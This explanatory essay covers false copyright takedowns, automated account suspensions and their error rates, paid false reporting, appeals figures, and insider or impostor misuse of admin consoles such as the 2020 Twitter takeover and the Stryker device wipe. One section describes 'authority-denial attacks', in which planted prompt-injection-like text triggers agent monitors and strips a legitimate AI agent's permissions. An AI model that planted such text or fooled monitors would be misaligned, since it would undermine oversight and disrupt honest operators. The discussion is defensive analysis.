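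According to the complaint, the men appeared to be connected with T-shirt websites and wanted their competitors removed from the search results. They claimed to represent Amazon, Taylor Swift and several sports teams. One notice, supposedly sent on behalf of Elon Musk, objected to a T-shirt reading "Pharmacy Technician". Another came from a company whose address was a family home in Albuquerque, and the homeowner had never heard of the company.

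Neither man answered the suit, so nobody contested Google's evidence, and a federal court in California granted Google a default judgment in September 2024 (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*). Google had sued for damages as well as an injunction, but it asked for no money when it requested the default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. Slashdot's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who 'Weaponized' DMCA Takedowns* reports that the injunction bars the men from sending false notices or opening new Google accounts. A US court can do little to enforce the injunction in Vietnam, and people who have already opened dozens of accounts under false names could open more.

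Itch.io is an online shop and host for independent video games. In December 2024, BrandShield, a company that uses AI to look for misuse of its clients' brands, noticed a user's fan page there for a game by the toymaker Funko. BrandShield reported the page for phishing, the use of fake pages to steal personal details, to both the company that ran itch.io's servers and the registrar, the company through which itch.io held its web address. Itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, said he removed the page and told both companies. The server company closed the case, but the registrar did not reply and some days later disabled the whole domain, which took every game on the site offline for several hours.

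Funko and BrandShield said they had asked for the removal of only one page. But a registrar can only switch a whole domain on or off, so acting on a complaint means taking down the entire site, whatever the sender intended. Corcoran suspected that nobody had read his reply and that an automatic deadline had run out. If he was right, the shutdown went ahead even though he had done all he could to prevent it.

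The third case involved a genuine copyright owner. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent, and people posted copies on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice naming a project that belonged to the same family of "forks", or linked copies, as Anthropic's own public Claude Code project. GitHub disabled the whole family, about 8,100 projects, many of which contained only material that Anthropic had deliberately made public. Anthropic then withdrew the notice for everything except one project and 96 of its forks, and GitHub restored the rest.

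The takedown notice was too broad. An identity check would not have caught this, because Anthropic was the real sender and owned the leaked code. GitHub could have caught it by comparing a few of the forks with the leaked code before disabling thousands. The quick reversal depended on the sender being willing to admit the mistake.

### What the remedies would cost genuine victims

Every safeguard against false notices also delays or burdens people who send true ones. These safeguards do the most harm to people whose intimate images are published without their consent, because strangers can copy an image thousands of times in two days, and a later court award can't undo that. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, requires platforms to remove such images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.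 The Act has no counter-notice procedure, and it protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith. It therefore gives platforms even more reason than the DMCA does to remove an image before checking the claim.

Checking senders' identities would have stopped the sender who posed as Elon Musk. Press freedom advocates and a former Google search specialist told Waugh that the lack of such checks was a serious weakness. But checks would require victims of intimate image abuse to give a platform identity documents while in great distress, and some victims are children who have no such documents. Revealing a user's identity to the other party is a separate danger. One company told Urban and colleagues that allegedly abusive former husbands had filed copyright complaints because a counter-notice would reveal their ex-wives' addresses. The company suggested a proxy service that would let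 users contest a claim, and accept legal responsibility if they lost, without revealing their identity to the complainant. This would allow identity checks without giving an abuser the victim's address.

A refundable deposit works best against bulk senders. The search specialist Pedro Dias described firms that file 1,000 claims and are satisfied if 10 succeed. With a €20 deposit, forfeited on rejection, the 990 failures would cost €19,800, or nearly €2,000 for each success. The deposit would barely deter someone trying to suppress a single corruption story. Freelancers already charge about that much to file one notice. A victim whose pictures appear at 200 addresses would have to pay €4,000 in advance, so urgent claims like these would need an exemption. Liars would then imitate those claims to avoid the deposit.

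Harsher penalties would deter senders whom a court can reach, but they would not have reached the two men in Vietnam. Urban and her colleagues propose making senders liable for reckless falsehoods as well as knowing ones, extending the penalty of perjury to the claim of infringement, and letting victims of false notices recover fixed sums without proving their losses. The record industry's US trade body objected that even a warning about liability might discourage valid claims. The researchers doubted this, since notices from individuals to Google Search had risen more than sevenfold in three years while Google displayed such a warning. The warning may still discourage a frightened person without a lawyer.

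A delay before removal gives the target time to respond. According to YouTube's *Submit a copyright removal request*, a claimant can choose to schedule a removal for seven days later, so that the uploader can act first. A week's wait may do little harm to a photographer whose picture was used without payment, but for an intimate image it would run five days past the legal deadline. Copyright owners also object to waiting when a new film leaks, because copies spread in the meantime. A fixed delay therefore makes sense only where the harm grows slowly, and the intermediary has to decide which complaints those are.

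Notifying whoever posted the material harms victims the least if the message goes out at the moment of removal. Advance warning could let an abuser move the images elsewhere, but a message sent afterwards reveals only what the missing page already does, as long as it leaves out the victim's name. Such a message would have spared Press Gazette from learning from strangers that its article had been removed. But notice only helps if somebody reads the reply before the deadline takes effect, as itch.io found.

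### Complaints against agents in a registry

Registries of AI agents are starting to include the same channel. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry where customers and other agents can look up an agent, check what it can do and find out how to pay it. The registry keeps detailed records on ordinary servers and stores a compact fingerprint of each record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter.

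TessIndex may automatically delete or deactivate an agent if the registry's own verifiers test it against published rules and find that it has behaved maliciously, or if someone reports it and the report is "validated". The agent then disappears from searches and from the system that assigns work, although the registry may keep its history for use in disputes. An agent that sells office chairs would lose new customers who find it through the registry, just as the T-shirt shops did when Google removed their pages.

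If validation only means confirming that the form is complete, organised groups could remove a competitor by filing many complete forms. If the reviewer has to reproduce the harmful behaviour, false reports will usually fail, but a dangerous agent stays available during the test. The registry can list an agent as "suspended" as well as "revoked", so an operator could suspend an agent on moderate evidence and delete it only after a full review. An honest seller still loses its orders while its agent is suspended.

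The blockchain would make the familiar trick of backdating harder. Backdating an article works because anyone can put any date on a web page, whereas the owner of a registry entry can't choose its date. But a thief who copies an agent from elsewhere and registers it before its real author does will have a genuine earlier date. A reviewer who treats that date as proof of authorship would then deactivate the original.

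## Automatic suspensions and organised false reporting

A takedown notice has a sender and identifies the disputed material. Platforms also suspend accounts without a complaint when their own software detects a pattern associated with abuse.

The software combines measurable facts about an account, called signals, into a score. These signals include where the account's owner signs in, how fast the account sends requests, what it uploads and how many users have reported it. If the score passes a threshold, the software marks the account as suspended, and every service that checks the account's status refuses its requests. A person may review the case later if the owner appeals.

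On 17 October 2026 Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, which was holding protests against President Trump across the United States that day. The page was unavailable for about 90 minutes, and the organisers waited longer to regain control of it. Instagram's owner, Meta, first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. According to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026), Meta then traced the error to a tool of Anthropic's Claude that was reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that looked like bot activity. Meta did not identify the tool or the person running it. An AI agent is a bot, so a rule that uses speed to tell people from programs will flag a useful agent as readily as a malicious one.

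Links between accounts widen the scope of a suspension. In November 2026 the developer Ed Andersen tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone, and Google froze his payments account. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports Andersen as saying that the freeze stopped his income from AdSense, Google's advertising service, and that this suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that pays video makers. He kept the rest of his Google account, though many people who shared the story thought he had lost everything.

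### Why most suspensions can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts are abusive, and its detector automatically suspends 95% of the abusive accounts and 0.5% of the rest. It would suspend 9,500 abusive accounts and 49,950 innocent ones, so only 16% of the suspensions would be correct.

In general, if p is the share of accounts that are abusive, s the share of abusers the detector catches and f the share of innocent users it flags, the share of suspensions that are right is

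ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When p is tiny, f matters far more than s. The table applies the formula to some changes the platform might make.

| Change | Abusers suspended | Innocent users suspended | Suspensions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 | 49,950 | 16% |
| Catch every abuser | 10,000 | 49,950 | 17% |
| Cut false flags to a tenth | 9,500 | 4,995 | 66% |
| Require two independent detectors to agree | 9,025 | about 250 | 97% |

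The large drop in wrongful suspensions in the last row leaves 475 more abusers running, and it holds only if the two detectors make their mistakes on different accounts. Two detectors that both react to fast reading would both have flagged the No Kings account. If their errors overlap completely, the second detector prevents no wrongful suspensions.

### Mistaken bans

In February 2021 Google disabled the account of a San Francisco father, known publicly only as Mark, after he photographed his toddler's genitals to document a painful swelling. The Independent reported in August 2022, following a New York Times investigation, that he was still trying to recover his Google phone plan and more than ten years of emails, contacts and family pictures. The digital rights group EFF describes a similar case involving a father in Houston. Police in both cities cleared the men, but Google refused to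 reinstate Mark even after he sent it their conclusion.

According to EFF, Google employees took part in that decision, examining the flagged photograph and then the rest of Mark's collection. A reviewer who doesn't know that a picture was taken for a medical consultation can repeat the software's mistake.

An automatic suspension can also hit an innocent person when the detector has identified a file correctly. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google suspended Mark Russo, an app developer, after he uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained images of child abuse. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he was still locked out for months.

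Google has strong reasons to act quickly on child abuse material, and the law often requires it to. In 2021 the company filed more than 600,000 reports of such material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). Nobody outside Google knows how many of those accounts belonged to people like Mark.

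Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely more on AI to judge accounts and handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who taught English from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for fraud in March, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

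Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff did and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about. Both claims may be true, but the original error rate is unpublished, so the 13% figure doesn't show how many people lose their accounts by mistake. If similar models are used for both the initial decision and the appeal, they may well make the same mistakes.

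### Bans for sale

Anyone can file a user report. Sellers charged as little as $5 to get an Instagram account banned, according to PetaPixel's *Scammers Accept Cash to Get Anyone Banned from Instagram* (2021). They were also connected to at least one service that restored banned accounts, sometimes for thousands of dollars, so they could profit from both a ban and its reversal.

A Motherboard investigation, summarised by PetaPixel, found free scripts that report one account repeatedly. One script stopped after about 40 reports to avoid hitting Instagram's limit. Those reports reflect one person's opinion, so a platform that counts them as 40 independent reports makes the same error as one that treats two copies of a detector as independent.

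Other methods need only one convincing report. ProPublica investigated a seller called OBN, who described taking a verified Instagram account, changing its name, photograph and posts to match his target's, and then reporting the target as the impostor. False copyright notices that rely on backdated articles work in a similar way, because the person reporting also fabricates the supposed original.

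Sellers exaggerate, so their advertisements are poor evidence of how often false reporting works. Meta's lawsuit against one seller, Idriss Qibaa, is better evidence, because the company had little reason to publicise the weakness of its reporting tools. Court Watch reports the allegation that Instagram disabled accounts on the same day Qibaa submitted false reports, and reinstated some of them that day. After Meta banned Qibaa, he allegedly opened new accounts.

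False reports can harm an account even if they don't get it banned. AlgorithmWatch's *The Insta-mafia* cites a marketing professional who said a Facebook representative had confirmed that the company may show posts from often-reported accounts to fewer people. Facebook doesn't notify the account's owner, who therefore has no decision to appeal.

### Appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many owners appeal and how many appeals succeed. The latest figures are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The 2025 figures come from its previous half-yearly update and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the 2024 figures come from Anthropic (2025).

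| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about twenty-fivefold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to admit them.

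The number of wrongful bans is harder to estimate. The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4% of the bans in the same half-year, but only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If those who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in total. That is probably too high, since someone who registered a thousand accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal each ban. The true number could be almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

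Social media companies reverse a larger share of the decisions that users contest. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of 165 million contested decisions. These decisions included removing posts and reducing visibility as well as suspending accounts.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also lets users take disputes to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and three other platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it had received more than 14,000 requests to review account suspensions by March 2026, over 5,000 of them within its remit. It asks the platform for the last post that allegedly broke the rules, but rarely receives it in suspension cases. It had been able to examine the evidence in fewer than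 150 cases, and disagreed with the platform in 35% of those.

When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may decide for the user by default. It made 7,378 default decisions in the year, mostly about suspensions. These decisions do not show that the suspensions were wrong, and they may not restore an account, because they do not bind the platforms. The Centre also cannot take cases about impersonation, hacked accounts or child abuse material, which excludes Mark and anyone whom a seller like OBN has reported as an impostor.

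### When a whole organisation loses access

On 17 April 2026 the financial technology company Belo lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Anthropic emailed the company about a breach of its usage policy without naming the rule, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that access returned after 15 hours and that the cause was apparently a false positive. Until then, according to NDTV, staff had no access to their past conversations, the "skills" they had set up for Claude or its connections with other software.

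In the forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology firm, described a similar ban that month affecting about 70 users. Nobody has confirmed this account. According to the post, each employee received an individual email with a link to a personal appeal, so the author at first looked for something they had done wrong, and the firm learned only from its internal chat that everyone had lost access.

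The best-documented case comes from cloud computing. Railway runs software for about three million users, partly on its own machines and partly on servers rented from Google and Amazon. On 19 May 2026, Google's automated systems suspended Railway's production account in a sweep that affected many customers. Railway's monitoring triggered an alert at 22:10 UTC and Google restored access to the account at 22:29, but the service was down for about eight hours (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*).

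Google's suspension had halted the servers and cut off the disks and network connections, and reversing it did not restore them. Each needed separate recovery. The disks were ready shortly before midnight, but the network was not working again until about 01:30.

The suspension also cut off programs on machines that Google did not run. Railway's programs on its own hardware and on Amazon's kept running, but the computers that direct visitors to them relied on a list of addresses held at Google. Those computers had saved a copy of the list, which began to expire at 22:35, and after that nobody could reach the programs. As Railway's service recovered, it sent GitHub so many repeated requests that GitHub's automatic limits, which are meant to stop abuse, blocked some users' logins and software builds.

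TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports Google's account that it had detected a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users beforehand. Railway says that nobody contacted it. A surge does make a broad sweep more accurate. If 5% of the 10 million accounts in the earlier example were abusive instead of 0.1%, the same detector would be right in 91% of its suspensions, but it would still suspend 47,500 innocent customers, almost as many as before.

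### Authority-denial attacks

Automatic supervision of agents creates a similar opening for attackers. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a system that adjusts an agent's permissions as the evidence about it changes. Monitors supply the evidence, such as a test result, a measurement of market conditions or a sign that the agent has begun following instructions planted in a web page. The system discards evidence that has expired or no longer fits the agent's situation, works out which claims the rest supports, and uses those claims to set the agent's permissions under the owner's policy. The permissions can never exceed a ceiling the owner has set. An agent that loses support for one claim might still be allowed to recommend purchases but not to make them.

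Every change in permissions advances a counter called the authority epoch. Suppose a purchasing agent gets approval for an order under epoch 41. While the order waits in a queue, a monitor reports a problem, the agent's permissions shrink and the counter moves to 42. A checkpoint then rejects the order, as Zhu and Wang's fence would, because its approval carries the old number. When the permissions return, the counter moves to 43, so the order still needs a new approval.

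In an authority-denial attack, someone plants evidence that appears to incriminate a legitimate agent, so that the system keeps withdrawing the agent's permissions. The attacker doesn't need a password or a false identity, only a way to put content where the monitors will detect it. For example, a supplier's rival could put text on a product page that looks like an attempt to hijack the purchasing agent. Even if the agent ignores the text, an oversensitive monitor may report that the agent has read hostile instructions. The agent then loses its permission to place orders, its pending orders lapse, and the rival can repeat the attack as soon as the permissions are restored.

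Shajari's main defence is to match the response to the kind of evidence. A failed cryptographic check, which shows that somebody has altered protected data, can justify an immediate stop. Odd behaviour is more ambiguous, so the system might only record it, or act only if it persists or a second source confirms it. Shajari also suggests limiting the response to the affected tasks, so that a suspicious product page does not cancel unrelated orders. Hysteresis, requiring more to reverse a change than to make it, would stop permissions from switching rapidly on and off. Recovery would follow an audited procedure.

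Shajari has neither built nor tested these defences, and each has a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Two monitors that read the same product page will confirm each other's mistake. Hysteresis makes every false alarm last longer, so an attacker needs fewer of them. Waiting for confirmation gives a hijacked agent more time to act. The proposal also assumes that nobody can forge or suppress evidence on its way from the monitors, and its experiments did not measure how much legitimate work false evidence would interrupt.

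### Restrictions, reviews and warnings

A platform can often restrict an account without closing it. Instagram could have slowed the No Kings account's reading to a human pace and left its page up for the protesters. Google says that people who misuse its Gemini models normally lose only that service, after a warning, and keep the rest of their account. Sharma notes that this policy does not help someone whom Google's anti-hijacking software flags by mistake. Days earlier, the software had wrongly flagged a developer who was trying to verify his identity for Google's coding app.

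Partial restrictions suit doubtful cases, because an innocent user loses less and can carry on while the platform investigates. They are weaker against someone who has already taken over an account and needs only one payment to go through. They must also be visible to the account's owner, or they become the quiet demotion that AlgorithmWatch described.

Human review before suspension is practical for a small platform. At ten minutes each, the 59,450 flags in the worked example would take about 9,900 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people. At the same rate, Anthropic's 11.4 million bans would have taken 1.9 million hours, or about 2,000 people working full time for those six months. It therefore makes sense to reserve prior review for accounts that many others depend on. Railway was paying Google about $2 million a month, according to The Stack, and a telephone call before the suspension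 would have cost almost nothing by comparison.

Such a rule should count the people who depend on an account as well as what its owner pays. Even then, most individuals would have only an appeal form. The developer Google wrongly suspended in November was back within a day, after millions of people had seen his post and a Google DeepMind employee had publicly promised a fix. Prior review would also give abusers a reason to hide inside large accounts, for instance by renting servers through Railway or a similar company. During the review, the provider could stop a suspect account from starting new machines and leave the existing ones running, but any machine already mining cryptocurrency would continue until the review ended.

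A warning before suspension would have let Belo save its work and look for what had triggered the alarm. Such warnings work best when an honest owner could fix the fault, as with an agent that reads too fast, and when little harm can happen in the meantime.

A warning helps an attacker who can use the notice period. Someone who has stolen an account may read the warning before the owner does, then copy the files, move the money and lock the owner out. A spammer can prepare replacement accounts. A detailed warning also reveals the threshold, and the reporting script that stopped at 40 shows that abusers will stay just below a limit they know. In these cases the platform should suspend the account without warning and notify the owner at the same moment through a channel the intruder is unlikely to control. Google's plan to let more suspended users verify themselves by text message uses such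 a channel, since someone who has broken into a mailbox may not have the owner's phone. For a company account, the platform could call a second administrator.

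## Administrative tools, insiders and impostors

A platform's support staff need to be able to reverse wrongful suspensions. They usually do this through an internal administration console, a program for changing users' accounts. They can also use it to start a password reset for an owner who is locked out or close an account that breaks the rules. Security staff use similar tools to lock out hijackers.

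An employee signs in to the console with their own login, and the account database accepts the changes the console sends. The console can't require the account owner's password, since many owners seek help because they have lost it. Unless the company adds limits, one employee's login can be used to change any account.

Device-management software gives a company's administrators similar power over its laptops and phones. Each device regularly checks a central server for commands and carries them out. One command erases the device, which is useful if it is lost. A company that hosts AI agents needs similar tools, and anyone who controls an administrator's login can use them to stop the agents without forging an order.

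### The Twitter takeover of July 2020

On 15 July 2020, posts from the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and other famous people promised to double any bitcoin that readers sent them. The posts brought in more than $118,000. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates cryptocurrency companies, investigated and published its findings that October.

The attackers had phoned Twitter employees and posed as the company's IT department, according to CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials*. They offered to fix problems with the VPN, the encrypted connection that staff used to reach Twitter's network from home. The call was plausible because such problems were common after the move to remote work. They directed employees to a copy of Twitter's VPN page at a similar web address. As an employee typed a password into the copy, the attackers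 entered it on the real page. Twitter's system then asked the employee to confirm the login, and some did.

The first employee the Twitter hackers deceived had no access to the console. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* quotes the DFS finding that they used that employee's login to read Twitter's internal websites and learn about its other systems. They then called employees who did have access. Cooley (2020) writes in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* that four employees gave up their credentials in all. DFS found no evidence that any of them knowingly helped the hackers.

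Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reported that the attackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven.

*Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid Hack* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) cites two former employees who said that more than 1,000 staff and contractors could change account settings and hand control to others. Twitter declined to comment on the number and said it strictly limited access. If the figure is right, the attackers had many people they could target. If each person has a 1 in 200 chance of believing an attacker's call, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people believes it is 1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99%. With 20 people, it is about 10%. More calls also make it more likely that somebody raises the alarm, and Twitter got its first warning from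 employees who reported the calls. Even so, it did not finish removing the attackers' access until 8:41 p.m., more than six hours after the bitcoin posts began.

### How Twitter's response blocked tornado warnings

Twitter stopped verified accounts from posting while it investigated. These accounts had a blue check mark, which Twitter gave to many public figures and official bodies. If Twitter had locked only the accounts that were posting the scam, anyone who still had access to the console could have moved on to other accounts.

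The National Weather Service's office in Lincoln, Illinois, had a verified account with more than 17,000 followers. WGLT's *Twitter Hack Response Takes Out Weather Service Account During Tornado Scare* reports that the office posted nothing of its own between 4:49 and 7:38 that evening, while tornado warnings were in effect in its area. The block may have been shorter than that gap, since it could have begun some time after the last post. Fox News reported that several other Weather Service accounts could not post warnings either.

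The office could still repost messages from other accounts, so on advice from its regional headquarters it reposted warnings from an automated Weather Service account. It also kept publishing on its website and on Facebook. Nobody has reported that the block caused an injury, but a resident who relied on the office's Twitter posts could have missed a warning.

The blue check mark was a poor guide to which accounts were in danger. The weather office had one, though the attackers had not touched its account, and none of the accounts whose data they downloaded was verified. Twitter also locked accounts that had recently changed their passwords. This matched the attack more closely, because the attackers took over accounts by resetting passwords, but it also locked out people who had changed their own.

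To guard against another takeover, Twitter restricted its staff's access to the internal tools for at least two weeks after the attack. It warned that this would slow its responses to support requests and reported posts.

### Insiders

President Trump's Twitter account disappeared for 11 minutes on 2 November 2017. Twitter said a customer-support employee had deactivated it by mistake, according to Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017). BuzzFeed News' *This Is The Man Who Deactivated The President’s Twitter Account* reported that the worker was a contractor who had been in the job for about four months.

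The contractor later told TechCrunch that a user had reported Trump's account towards the end of their last shift. According to Scroll.in's summary of the interview, the contractor started the deactivation, closed the computer and left the building, and the account went down afterwards. WGBH (2017) had at first speculated that the deactivation was an act of civil disobedience. A log of who pressed what could not show whether it was a mistake or a protest, because both would leave the same entry.

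Twitter then limited access to national leaders' accounts to a much smaller group. Menn and colleagues suggest this could explain why the 2020 attackers took over Biden's account but not Trump's.

In 2018, a company based in Ohio reduced the duties and system access of Davis Lu, one of its software developers. Lu responded by planting code that crashed servers and deleted colleagues' profiles, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. One program regularly checked whether Lu's account was still enabled in Active Directory, the system that held the company's staff accounts, and would lock everyone out if it was not.

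On 9 September 2019 the company put Lu on leave and disabled his account. This triggered the program, which affected thousands of users around the world and helped cause losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison that August.

Disabling the account was the normal precaution, but here it set off the damage. Even without malice, a payroll program that an employee set up under a personal account may stop when the employee leaves and the company closes the account. Administrators can look for programs that depend on an account before disabling it, but only on machines they can reach. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* reports that Lu's code ran on a server that only he could access.

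### Stryker and Triton

On 11 March 2026, attackers remotely erased tens of thousands of employee devices at Stryker, an American medical technology company. Paganini (2026) reports in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* that Stryker's medical devices remained safe to use, but its electronic ordering systems went offline and customers had to order through sales representatives. Handala, a pro-Palestinian hacking group, claimed responsibility.

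The attackers reportedly sent the erase command through Intune, Microsoft's device-management software. According to the security company SOCRadar, reports suggest that they took over one administrator's account and used it to create another with the highest level of access. The figure of nearly 80,000 devices in three hours comes from a single anonymous source quoted by the news site BleepingComputer. Handala claimed more than 200,000 systems (McCann, 2026, *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*), but attackers have a reason to exaggerate.

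Stryker has not confirmed the full sequence, but a US government alert makes the general method more credible. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) responded to the attack by warning organisations about the misuse of legitimate device-management software. Stryker and Microsoft contributed to the alert.

In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to target the safety controllers at a Saudi plant. They reached the workstation that engineers used to program the controllers and tried to install their own code from there. That code could have let them shut the plant down at will or prevent a shutdown when the plant needed one.

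Each controller had several processors that checked one another's results, and a disagreement between them caused the accidental shutdown that exposed the malware. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left the switch set to allow it.

### Cloudflare's storage outage

An honest employee can cause similar damage by choosing the wrong target. Other companies use Cloudflare's R2 service to store files for their websites and apps. On 6 February 2025, a Cloudflare employee handling a complaint about a phishing site stored on R2 disabled the gateway through which all R2 customers reached their files, instead of disabling only that site. According to Cloudflare (2025), every request to R2 failed for 59 minutes, as did uploads and video delivery on Stream, its video service.

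Cloudflare's software normally separated the company's own accounts from its customers'. But the tool for handling complaints did not recognise the account that ran R2 as internal, so it let the employee switch the gateway off.

Engineers found the cause at 08:42, 28 minutes after the outage began. Four minutes later they tried to turn the gateway back on and found that their administration tool depended on R2, so they had to ask an operations team with deeper access to the system. Service returned at 09:13, which means more than half the outage passed after they had found the cause. The stored files survived, but Cloudflare lost some of its customers' activity logs.

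### Which safeguards would have worked

Four safeguards could limit this kind of damage. A company can require a second person to approve an action, limit what one person may change, grant access only for the duration of a single task, or delay an action so that somebody has time to cancel it. The judgements in the table are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody has replayed these incidents with the safeguards in place.

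| Case | Second approver | Limit on scope | Short-lived access | Delayed execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's account, 2017 | Probably | Yes, if few staff could change leaders' accounts | No | Only if somebody reviewed the pending action |
| Twitter takeover, 2020 | Probably, unless the attackers could approve their own requests | Partly, by protecting some accounts | Partly, by leaving fewer useful logins to steal | Yes, if the owners received a warning |
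| Davis Lu | Only if it covered new code | Partly | No | No |
| Stryker | Probably, unless the attackers could create an approver | Yes, for most devices | Partly | Only if somebody was watching |
| Triton | No | Yes, if no remote login could reach the controllers | Yes, if staff had turned the key back | No |
| Cloudflare | Probably | Yes | No | Only if the tool showed what it would disable |

The Twitter attack offers some direct evidence that a second check helps. The attackers used stolen logins to post from 45 accounts. They used the same logins to request the stored data of 59 other accounts, and Twitter refused 52 of those requests because its staff checked them by hand. CPO Magazine does not explain how the other seven got through.

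DFS believed that requiring a second employee to verify powerful actions could have stopped the attack. But the attackers deceived four employees, and with two suitable logins they could have made a request and approved it themselves. The approver therefore needs to confirm the request independently, for example by contacting the account's owner. DFS also thought that hardware security keys could have prevented the attack. Such a key works only with the web address it was registered with, so the attackers could not have logged in with what an employee entered on the fake VPN page.

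Requiring a second person to approve account changes takes staff time. If a platform's staff make 20,000 changes a day and each check takes three minutes, the checks take 1,000 hours a day, or the work of about 125 full-time employees. John Adams, a former Twitter security engineer, proposed requiring two people only for accounts with more than 10,000 followers. Cloudflare chose to restrict the rule by type of action, so an employee there will need a second person's approval to disable a product when the complaint system has not recommended it.

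At Stryker, the attackers could reportedly create a new administrator, which might have let them supply their own second approver. CISA therefore recommends requiring a second approval for changes to administrators' permissions as well as for erasing devices. A stricter version divides the signing key among several people, so no single login can issue a valid order.

Lu's case needs a different check, because he wrote his own program to lock people out instead of using an administration tool. Stopping him would have required a colleague to review the code before it ran and the company to prevent him from keeping a server to himself.

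Limits on scope would have been the surest protection at Cloudflare, since they don't depend on a second employee noticing the mistake. Cloudflare has since blocked its tools from disabling services that run in its own accounts. At Stryker, a limit on how many devices could be erased per hour would have helped more. If the reported figures are right, the attackers erased an average of more than seven devices a second for three hours. A limit of 50 an hour would have held the total to 150. Changes to the limit would need their own protection, or attackers could raise it first.

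Short-lived access works best against stolen logins. If Twitter's staff had received access to an account only while handling a request from its owner, far fewer than 1,000 logins would have been useful to an attacker at any moment. An attacker who could also fake a support request would still have got in. The key switch on the plant's controllers is a physical version of this safeguard, but works only if somebody turns it back after each use. Automatic expiry could have made things worse for Lu's employer, because his program was set to activate when his access ended.

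A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to intervene. The 2017 deactivation took effect only after the contractor had left, and nobody cancelled it. The erasures at Stryker reportedly began at 5:00 UTC, 1 a.m. at its Michigan headquarters, so an hour's delay would have helped only if somebody on the night shift was watching. At Twitter, delaying password resets by a day and sending a warning to the owner's existing email address would probably have stopped most of the takeovers, but it would also have made genuine owners wait a day to recover hijacked accounts.

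Delays and second approvals are most dangerous when the action is an emergency stop, because a harmful AI agent keeps running while the administrator waits. It makes more sense to let one person pause a single agent at once, since a colleague can usually restart it, and to require a second person before anyone deletes the agent or halts every agent on the service. Somebody still needs emergency access in case the second person is asleep or the approval system is down. Cloudflare's engineers recovered R2 only because another team had that kind of access. Anyone who stole such access could bypass the other safeguards, so it needs at least as much protection as the ordinary console.

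## Remote disabling of products by their makers

The administrators at Twitter and Cloudflare worked on services their own companies ran. Many makers have similar power over products they have already sold, because the products still connect to the makers' servers.

Some products need a server to work at all. A smart-home hub may send every instruction to the maker's server, which works out what the lights and locks should do. The maker can disable such a hub by switching off the server, without sending the hub a command.

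A signed update replaces the product's software. The product installs only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, which blocks updates from anyone else but doesn't prevent the maker from removing a feature.

A maker can disable a particular machine by sending it a lock command, often over the mobile network. The command leaves the software in place, but the machine will not start until it receives an unlock command. The maker can also withdraw a licence, a digital permission that the product checks before it opens a book or runs a program. The device still works, but the owner can no longer use whatever the licence covered.

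### Early warnings

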